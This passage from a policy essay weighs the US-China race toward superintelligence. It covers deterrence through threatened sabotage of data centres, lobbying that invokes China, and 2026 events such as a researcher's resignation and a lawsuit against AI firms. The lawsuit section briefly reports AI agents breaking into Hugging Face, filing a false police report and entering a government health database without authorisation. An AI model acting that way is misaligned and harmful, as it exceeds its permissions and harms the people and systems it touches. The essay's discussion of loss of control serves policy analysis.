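- China might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that neither side had time to be careful.

If China can steal American models, it keeps pace with the United States. Good security could prevent the theft, but China would then have more reason to attack.

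People have wanted such an attack before. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that in the early nuclear age, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases, the stronger side let its rival build the bomb. That is somewhat reassuring, but a country can deter a nuclear-armed rival by building its own nuclear weapons, which wouldn't work against a rival whose AI had made those weapons useless.

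Rendall and colleagues expect the temptation to attack a rival to grow once its AI is visibly improving itself. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Taiwan makes the danger worse, because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

If Fearon is right that AI can't cancel nuclear deterrence, either side has much less reason to attack, but leaders would still have to believe him. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that peace depends on what leaders think a rival's AI can do, whether or not they are correct. Sarah Kreps uses a similar point to defend speed. According to the editors' summary of the piece by Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have, and that a faster and more transparent race would shorten it. Transparency is the difficult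 part, since governments that fear losing usually keep secrets.

A race could also make accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues expect it to speed up the automation of warfare and leave people less time to decide in a crisis. A country falling behind might even let a computer decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

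Katzke and Futerman argue that if the racers' assumption is right, loss of control would be both worse and more probable, though they don't estimate how likely it is. An AI that could defeat every army would be the worst possible one to lose control of. It would also have to improve very quickly to get so far ahead, and methods that controlled one version might fail on a much more capable one a few weeks later.

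Even a controlled superintelligence could end the democracy that built it. It would be developed in haste and secrecy, and would give a company, a project leader or a few officials a weapon that no army could resist. Aschenbrenner hopes that America's constitutional checks and balances would survive this. Katzke and Futerman reply that they may not survive a source of power that nobody can limit. American courts, elections and newspapers still seem to protect better against dictatorship than anything in China's political system. But the risk of an American dictatorship makes an American victory less valuable than supporters of racing usually assume.

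In their 2026 article, Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of racing. Two of them, war and loss of control, also appear in *The Manhattan Trap*. The third is that the United States could start a race and lose it. At most one country can win, and a government that turns a loose rivalry into an all-out race may give its opponent a reason to try much harder.

*The Manhattan Trap* shows that racing is very dangerous if the racers' own assumptions are true. That doesn't mean holding back is less dangerous. Aschenbrenner agrees that most of these risks are real, and he expects the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous". But he still wants to race because he thinks a lead is the best protection against those risks.

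### How would a country spend its lead?

In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would "cash in" part of its lead at the critical moment, perhaps by delaying for six months while AI was improving itself, or by moving much of its computing power to alignment research. He thinks it could do this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports him, since a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is.

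In late 2026, though, the American lead over China was probably much shorter than two years, even counting unreleased models. By Aschenbrenner's own reasoning, a lead that short is close to the most dangerous position to race from.

A leader also has to choose to use its lead to slow down. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company sometimes will, but they lasted only weeks and followed an embarrassing attack. The American government seems less willing. Arbel and Tokson quote the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, who said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believes that will probably want to use a lead to get further ahead.

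Racing also leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a race that doubles the speed of progress, which would halve the time researchers have to study each level of capability. Much of their work is testing models for dangerous behaviour, and these tests are of little use if nobody is willing to stop when a model fails.

Racers reply that safety research needs powerful models. Findings about weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong ones could do some of the research themselves. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both built plans around this idea. In 2023, it was a good argument against a long pause. It is less persuasive now that AI agents have broken into real companies, because researchers have plenty of dangerous behaviour to study and could use more time to study it. Some other problems, such as preventing a war over AI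 or keeping it away from terrorists, also need laws and agreements, and faster computers won't do much to speed those up.

A government that wants a lead so that it has more time for safety work can gain one without going faster. Better security stops a rival from copying the leader's models, and chip controls slow the rival down, although the rival may see those controls as an attack. Going faster leaves less time for safety work at home, and it may not widen the lead, because the rival may speed up too.

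### If only one side holds back

*Against racing to AGI* begins with a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the first section, except that each country gets 2 points if both race. It then lowers that payoff to 1 because a race is dangerous. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as when both hold back, because a lead might not be decisive.

Even with these changes, there is still a case for racing. A country now gets 3 whatever it does if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Even a slight suspicion that the rival will race is therefore a reason to race. The paper's conclusion depends more on two points that aren't in the table. Extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, and one country's restraint might make the other less likely to race, partly by keeping offers and threats possible.

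Aschenbrenner expects that agreements to hold back would fail. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have changed little. If both had agreed to keep none, the first to cheat could have dominated the other. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be like a ban on all nuclear weapons, because a few months of cheating could be decisive.

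The comparison depends on whether other countries would notice a secret project in time to respond. If the project needed a year to gain a decisive advantage and they noticed it after three months, they would have nine months to respond. Katzke and Futerman expect the necessary data centres to reveal a project early, but they concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far fewer chips. Until then, agreements have a better chance than Aschenbrenner allows, and Roussel and colleagues found conditions in which two selfish states would each want to keep an agreement.

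### Threatening to sabotage the winner

A country that holds back could also threaten to stop a rival that doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting its training runs, then attack its computers openly, and finally bomb its data centres. Because every state would know this, none would try to build such a system.

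Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat is believable because the project's owner would threaten everyone else's survival if the project succeeded, and the AI would do so if the owner lost control of it. They think states are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments agree on how they would respond to each provocation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside.

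Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work for long. *Against racing to AGI* points out that sabotage can destroy a data centre but not the knowledge of how to train AI more efficiently. As methods and chips improve, developers will need smaller facilities, which are easier to hide. Sabotage could therefore delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it.

Better defences might make the arrangement more dangerous. Even in wars, few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target, and AI could help companies find and fix their security weaknesses. If quiet sabotage stopped working, rivals would have only missiles left. The plan therefore conflicts with Aschenbrenner's, because the secure laboratories that protect an American lead from theft would also push a frightened rival towards open attack.

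Deterrence also depends on both sides recognising the same warning signs. Everyone can tell when a nuclear bomb has exploded, but a training run that crosses a dangerous line looks much like one that doesn't, and the line moves as AI improves. A government could bomb a data centre by mistake, or fail to see any reason to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, begins with the premise that China would expect an American superintelligence to remove the Communist Party from power or end China's status as a great power. If Chinese leaders don't expect that, they have little reason to risk a war.

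*Against racing to AGI* still doesn't reject sabotage. Both sabotage and a race would increase the risk of nuclear war, and the paper leaves open which would increase it more. It considers sabotage most worth discussing if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage were close and nothing else could prevent it. Sabotage is easier to defend as an emergency measure than as a permanent way to keep the peace.

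### Putting numbers on the choice

A rough calculation with invented numbers helps show which of these disagreements matters most. Suppose the United States can either race or hold back. An existential catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, a Chinese victory with the AI under control as a loss of 30, and any other outcome as 0.

- If the United States races, there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, China wins 20 per cent of the time.
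- If the United States holds back, there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, China wins 50 per cent of the time.

The expected loss from racing is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 30 = 24.8. The expected loss from holding back is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 30 = 23.5. Holding back is slightly better, but small changes to these numbers can reverse the result.

| What changes | Loss from racing | Loss from holding back | Better choice |
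|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.8 | 23.5 | Hold back |
| Both chances of catastrophe halve | 15.4 | 19.3 | Race |
| Both chances of catastrophe double | 43.6 | 32.0 | Hold back |
| A Chinese victory is half as bad | 22.4 | 16.8 | Hold back |
| A Chinese victory is twice as bad | 29.6 | 37.0 | Race |
| A lead makes racing as safe as holding back | 15.4 | 23.5 | Race |
| China slows down too and wins only 25% of the time | 24.8 | 16.8 | Hold back |

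The answer depends on both the danger of misaligned AI and the harm of a Chinese victory. With the original probabilities, racing is better if a Chinese victory is more than about a third as bad as extinction. If the chances of catastrophe double, that threshold rises to about 70 per cent.

The choice depends more on how much safety a lead provides than on how dangerous AI is or how bad Chinese rule would be. If racing brings no more risk of catastrophe than holding back, and also makes a Chinese victory less likely, then racing is better even if AI is very dangerous and Chinese rule would be mild. So someone terrified of misaligned AI could still favour racing, as Aschenbrenner does. But a lead of a few months is unlikely to make racing as safe as holding back, because spies could erase it and the government may not want to use it to work on safety.

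China's response matters almost as much. In the last row of the table, China slows down if the US holds back, and holding back would then be better even if a Chinese victory were as bad as extinction. Nobody has good evidence of how likely China is to respond that way. If it did, and a lead also made racing as safe as holding back, the two choices would come out almost equal, at 15.4 and 16.8.

People also disagree about whether human extinction would be worse than life under a dictatorship. Discussing the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Anyone who cares about future generations has a strong reason to side with Compton, unless they think a dictatorship backed by superintelligence would last for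 ever.

The table leaves out war. In the row where a lead makes racing as safe as holding back, racing is ahead by 8.1 points. If a war were half as bad as extinction, racing would lose that advantage by making war about 16 percentage points more likely.

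## How is the race with China used in political argument?

Since 2017, American companies, officials and lobbyists have often warned that losing the AI race to China would be a catastrophe. They have used this warning to get something specific, such as a defence contract, a ban on chip sales or relief from a proposed law. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

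### From Facebook's defence to the Pentagon's budget

In 2017, the year of China's first national plan for AI, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

Facebook has cited competition from China to argue against regulation. In April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies "fall behind Chinese competitors". A press photographer captured his notes, which included a reply to any proposal to split up the company: "break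 up strengthens Chinese companies".

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces this argument to 2021, when Congress was considering several antitrust bills. A lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that the bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then made a similar argument in a letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. At the time, China was also regulating Alibaba and Tencent more strictly and writing new data protection rules, so any competitive disadvantage from such measures would have affected China too.

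Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon had other reasons to buy AI, so it is unclear from these figures how much the warnings helped.

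The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, had more obvious influence. Its 2021 report warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer cites a WIRED investigation that traced the October 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission.

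### One argument for two chip policies

Both opponents and supporters of selling chips to China cite the wish to beat it. Amodei has long called for tighter export controls. The chipmaker Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* adds that poorly communicated controls have led other countries to push out American suppliers, which gives China an opening. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the Trump administration's turn towards exporting American AI partly to technology companies' wish for customers abroad.

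Nvidia favors selling chips to Chinese developers and Anthropic favors withholding them, and each position suits the company that holds it. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who need those chips. Both companies may also be sincere. The argument that "America must win" can't settle their disagreement, which is partly about whether withholding chips slows Chinese developers more than it helps China's own chip industry.

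### From a Californian bill to the 2026 elections

In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, notes that the bill's opponents also often made ordinary economic arguments, and that national security seems to be a more effective argument in Washington. The bill's defeat is therefore weak evidence of how effective the China argument is by itself.

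The argument became more prominent in Washington in 2025. On the day of his inauguration, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The next day, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that began "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". David Sacks, the White House AI czar, said that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 may have been good evidence for the decision, but it is very unlikely to have been the reason for it, since both came on the same day.

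In March 2025, OpenAI sent the US government its proposals for a national AI Action Plan. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, invoked it in every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by the government, and looser copyright restrictions on training data. Competition with China is a stronger argument for some of these than for others. More data centres would directly increase American computing power. A copyright exemption would save AI companies money even if China had no AI industry. But it would help them compete with China only if paying for the material, or doing without it, would seriously hold them back.

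The Action Plan, published that July, opens by describing the United States as in "a race to achieve global dominance". It calls for removing regulatory barriers, speeding up AI infrastructure projects, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the Pentagon. OpenAI got much of what it wanted on data centres and government use, though the administration had started loosening AI policy before OpenAI wrote to it. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the race Trump had embraced as having "no clear prize or finish line".

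Warnings about losing the race with China did not always succeed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it never became law. California and New York later passed the laws on frontier developers discussed earlier.

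AI companies and investors have put money into elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on political campaigns. In August 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates it considers friendly to AI and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta also launched two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and one for state candidates elsewhere.

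By 2026, some lobbyists were using China to discredit their opponents. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI's dangers with two Chinese scientists, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, claimed that Chinese propaganda was turning Americans against data centres and that Sanders was "walking right into it". Experts interviewed for Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* thought it far-fetched that China was driving opposition to data centres. Chinese state media usually exploit arguments that Americans are already having. The article cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

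Opponents of data centres responded by disputing that there is a race with China. *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026), by the environmental campaign group Food & Water Watch, calls the race a myth that gives technology companies free rein.

Zuckerberg was still making the argument in August 2026, eight years after his Senate testimony. Rendall and colleagues quote his call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, while the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead.

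### How researchers study the rhetoric

Most research on this rhetoric examines who used it and what they wanted. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the race with China to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Transformer's account of these campaigns is largely based on this paper. This method is good at showing who stood to gain but less good at showing what changed officials' minds, because public statements and later policies leave out most of the deliberation in between.

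*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the themes of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. One theme was "AI nationalism", which includes the idea that AI upholds a nation's values. Industry witnesses linked light regulation to American values, and several senators then made the same link. The witnesses may have persuaded them, but some senators may have already held this view.

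An early count suggests that the race wasn't yet a dominant theme in the news. For *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021), human annotators read articles from 2012 to 2019 and marked those that described AI as a competition between governments or companies. The paper's figures add up to 942 of the 14,072 articles that mentioned AI, or about 7 per cent. The share about the United States and China must have been smaller, because the count also included competition between companies, such as a Chinese company beating Facebook at speech recognition. The count ends three years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how common the theme has since become.

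*Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) uses Asian American and Asian diaspora studies to examine the racial side of the rhetoric. McInerney finds two older ideas in it, a "clash of civilisations", in which China and the West are natural opposites and so cooperation seems hopeless, and the Yellow Peril, a European and American fear of being overrun by Asians. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) gives a recent example of the warlike tone, in which Palantir's chief technology officer told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China".

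An interpretation like McInerney's can show that a statement resembles an older prejudice, but not how many people hold that prejudice. People can also fear what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI without thinking anything about Chinese people in general. The common claim that Chinese companies have an advantage because Chinese society cares less about privacy is harder to defend, because it generalises about a whole people and the AI Now Institute considers it poorly supported.

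Abiri takes a different approach by accepting that national security matters and asking whether deregulation improves it. Abiri calls the view under examination the "Regulation Sacrifice": an extra month of speed is always worth more to national security than any danger that oversight could remove. It depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri rejects:

- A lead in AI lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.
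- Safety rules slow innovation a great deal. Abiri argues that good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty.
- Going faster without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri expects it to make cyberattacks and disinformation worse first, then to spread the ability to make biological weapons, and finally to produce AGI that nobody can control.

The first objection is less decisive than it looks, because if rivals can catch up in months, an American lead is worth less, but a country that slows down could also lose its lead sooner. The evidence for the second is indirect because, as Abiri acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules. A rule that led carmakers to invent better engines may be a poor guide to the effects of one that makes an AI developer wait for test results. The third objection is the most convincing. A terrorist with a biological weapon also threatens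 national security, so a government has to consider the dangers a rule prevents as well as the delay it causes, though a particular rule could still do more harm than good.

### Can talk of a race start one?

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. It warns that the narrative could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely, even if nobody is racing yet. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly warns that the narrative of an AI arms race brings significant risks of its own.

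Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, explains how talk of a race could help create one. An American company tells US officials that whoever leads in AI will dominate permanently. Chinese leaders can hear this too. If they believe it, they have reason to do almost anything to catch up, or to stop American progress by disrupting the supply of chips, perhaps by attacking Taiwan. American officials then take China's response as proof that the company was right, and they hurry more. Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a similar "snowball effect" between American technology controls and China's retaliation.

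This can happen without anyone lying. In the stag hunt from the first section, each side is careful only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful too. If Chinese leaders put that likelihood at 60 per cent and a series of American speeches lowers their estimate to 45 per cent, racing becomes their better choice, even though the payoffs haven't changed. The speeches have this effect only if Chinese leaders treat them as a sign of what the United States will do.

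There is little direct evidence from China that this has happened. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the American Action Plan came out. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, reported by Sacks, an American who is sceptical of the race framing, and the participant may have been glad to blame Washington. Still, it suggests that American rhetoric could make China less cautious by weakening advocates of caution there, even if it doesn't persuade China's leaders to build superintelligence.

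Chinese policy has responded to American policy. Werner lists China's restrictions on exporting gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion chip fund announced in May 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) says the American controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and links them to China's work on models that need less computing power. But a country that can't buy chips would do these things without any American talk of a race. The 2024 fund was also China's third in a decade, so the country was subsidising chips well before the 2022 controls.

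The best-documented reaction to a rival's words is the American response to China's 2017 plan. The plan was partly an instruction to Chinese officials and companies, but Americans took it as a declaration of a contest for dominance and based years of warnings on it. Brookings considers both governments responsible, because both issued statements and plans that reinforced the idea that one country's gain was the other's loss.

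American talk of a race doesn't seem to have had an equally large effect in China. After nine years of it, the Chinese government had not publicly made superintelligence a national goal. This counts against the idea that talk alone will soon start a race, although the talk may have had effects that outsiders can't see.

### How to tell a cause from a report

If American officials are only reporting a Chinese race to superintelligence, Chinese budgets and orders should predate the American speeches. If the speeches are causing the race, Chinese policy should change after them, at a time when no new chip ban or technical breakthrough can explain the change. Internal Chinese documents that gave American statements as the reason for the change would be even better evidence that the speeches caused it.

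From 2022 to 2024, American talk of a race with China and controls on chip exports increased together, so timing did little to show which of them influenced Chinese policy. Since December 2025 they have no longer fully moved together, because Trump has kept talking about winning while allowing the sale of better chips to China. If the Chinese government began an AGI project under these conditions, American talk would be a more plausible cause than before. It would still not be the only plausible cause, because Chinese leaders can also see for themselves how capable AI has become.

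Readers can also check whether speakers change their message when the facts change. Someone who is reporting a race should sound less alarmed after learning that China's plans are mostly about factories and hospitals, but a speaker who is using the race to win a contract has no reason to.

Even officials' statements can be a poor guide to what they will do. In the spring of 2026, Bessent wrote on social media that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, which Bessent would lead.

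### An argument can be useful and true

People who defend the race framing reply that the rivalry is real. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports on a congressional hearing about China's efforts to steal America's lead in AI, where the committee's chairman called chip smuggling a pervasive threat. The smuggling implies that some people in China badly want the chips. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also accepted in 2018 that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy.

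They are also right that an argument can be true even if the people making it profit from it. A company that sells missile defences may be correct that a neighbouring country is building missiles. Likewise, showing that Palantir and OpenAI gain from fear of China does not refute their claims about China.

A speaker's interests affect how much we should rely on what they say. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats because they stood to gain. Suppose a company had a 90 per cent chance of warning about a race with China if there was one, and an 80 per cent chance if there wasn't. A listener who thought a race was as likely as not should be only about 53 per cent confident of one after hearing the warning. Budgets, chip purchases and published plans are better evidence because other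 people can check them.

Those who deny that there is a race may also have an interest in the argument, so their claims call for the same caution. Food & Water Watch wants to stop data centres, and Chinese diplomats want chips. Transformer reports that research organisations helped to shape Biden's policy towards China, and discloses that its own main funder also funded two of them.

Werner accepts that warnings about China could be reasonable if China were fully committed to the race while Washington lagged behind. In August 2024, he estimated that China was about a year behind the United States. The gap has since narrowed, which makes the warnings easier to defend, but there is still little public evidence that China is fully committed.

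Even if the rivalry with China is real, it doesn't justify everything people use it to argue for. It is a good reason to protect AI laboratories from Chinese spies. It is a much weaker reason to let them skip safety tests, because an American AI that escaped control would endanger Americans too, and it was never a strong reason to oppose breaking up Facebook.

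## What happens when the race is described as a threat to human survival?

People who warn that the AI race itself could end humanity want companies to slow down or stop, unlike most people who warn about losing to China. Since 2023 they have persuaded politicians, Nobel laureates and some of the companies' own staff, but no government has imposed the halt they want.

### From a six-month pause to a ban

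The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The open letter described AI labs as caught in an "out-of-control race". It asked them to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, but no leading lab announced a pause.

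That May, the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence didn't mention a race or ask anyone to slow down, which helps explain why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could all sign it. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists three more Anthropic leaders among the signatories. Britain announced its AI safety summit eight days later, but its prime minister had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic the week before the statement came out, so he was already interested. The president of the European Commission quoted the sentence in a speech that September.

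The day after the statement, TIME published *AI Is Not an Arms Race* by Katja Grace, whose organisation AI Impacts surveys AI researchers. Grace argued that the winner of this race might be the AI itself, and asked readers to stop assuming that rushing was in anyone's interest. She compared the competitors to people on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but each is tempted to sprint because somebody else might, and one sprinter can drown them all. Whether anyone should hurry depends on how much safer it is to go slowly, how bad it is to come second, and how the others will respond. Researchers have since examined each of these factors in formal models of the race.

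In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether a careful American lab or a careless Chinese one gets there first, so the argument for winning the race fails. They want an international treaty that bans such work and supervises large collections of AI chips, with states prepared to destroy data centres that break the rules. The book became a bestseller, but much of its case for a ban depends on a near-certainty of extinction that most AI researchers don't share.

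In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". People far less confident that superintelligence would cause human extinction could support this statement. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The prohibition had no end date, unlike the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter.

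### A resignation that reached 150 million views

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but too weak for the pressure it was under. Researchers could see the dangers but kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon didn't think private companies should make that decision alone.

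Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, adds that Coxon, who had worked at one of the companies, thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible lab. Tan calls this reasoning the saviour's trap.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both men still worked at Anthropic, so they had more to lose from saying this than an outside critic would.

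People had quit AI companies over safety before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar warning, his post drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's passed 150 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks timing explains much of the difference. Americans had turned against data centres that spring, and by September 77 per cent were worried about rising electricity rates, so a warning about AI companies reached an audience that was already angry. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the number of views is very weak evidence of whether Coxon is right.

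Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown later that week. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that those calls further increased public attention, which makes it hard to tell how much Coxon achieved alone. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also issued warnings a few days before he resigned.

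Coxon gave the public little to do. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that the post left people "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". The nonprofits that went to court two months later asked for something much more specific.

### The companies' own words in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits asked a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models. They say the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as their computers. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal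 with the threat.

Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Near the start, the nonprofits write "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", agreeing with the companies about the danger.

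A judge can't easily find that a company broke the law based on its chief executive's fears about the future. The nonprofits therefore also list things AI agents have already done, including the attack on Hugging Face, a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. These incidents are better evidence of unlawful harm than any forecast, but weaker grounds for stopping all new models, because a judge could order better security instead. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs, puts bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline and leaves extinction out.

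The lawsuit addresses the fear of stopping alone, because an order against all five companies would stop them together, much like the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma. The order wouldn't bind Chinese companies or American ones that aren't defendants. None of the five commented immediately, and the case was less than a month old in early December.

If frank warnings can be used against companies in court, their lawyers will want fewer of them, and companies could become less open about the dangers. Companies that sell shares to the public have less choice, because American securities law requires them to disclose important risks. Anthropic's registration statement had more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

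### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the organisation's sentence on extinction in 2023. The new statement says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The organisation's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signatories as a "rare coalition".

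*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges: Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral promise to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic's own policy shows that the second charge is accurate. The third is harder to judge, because Anthropic also says it helped to pass the Californian and New York laws, and a company can support a bill while trying to soften it.

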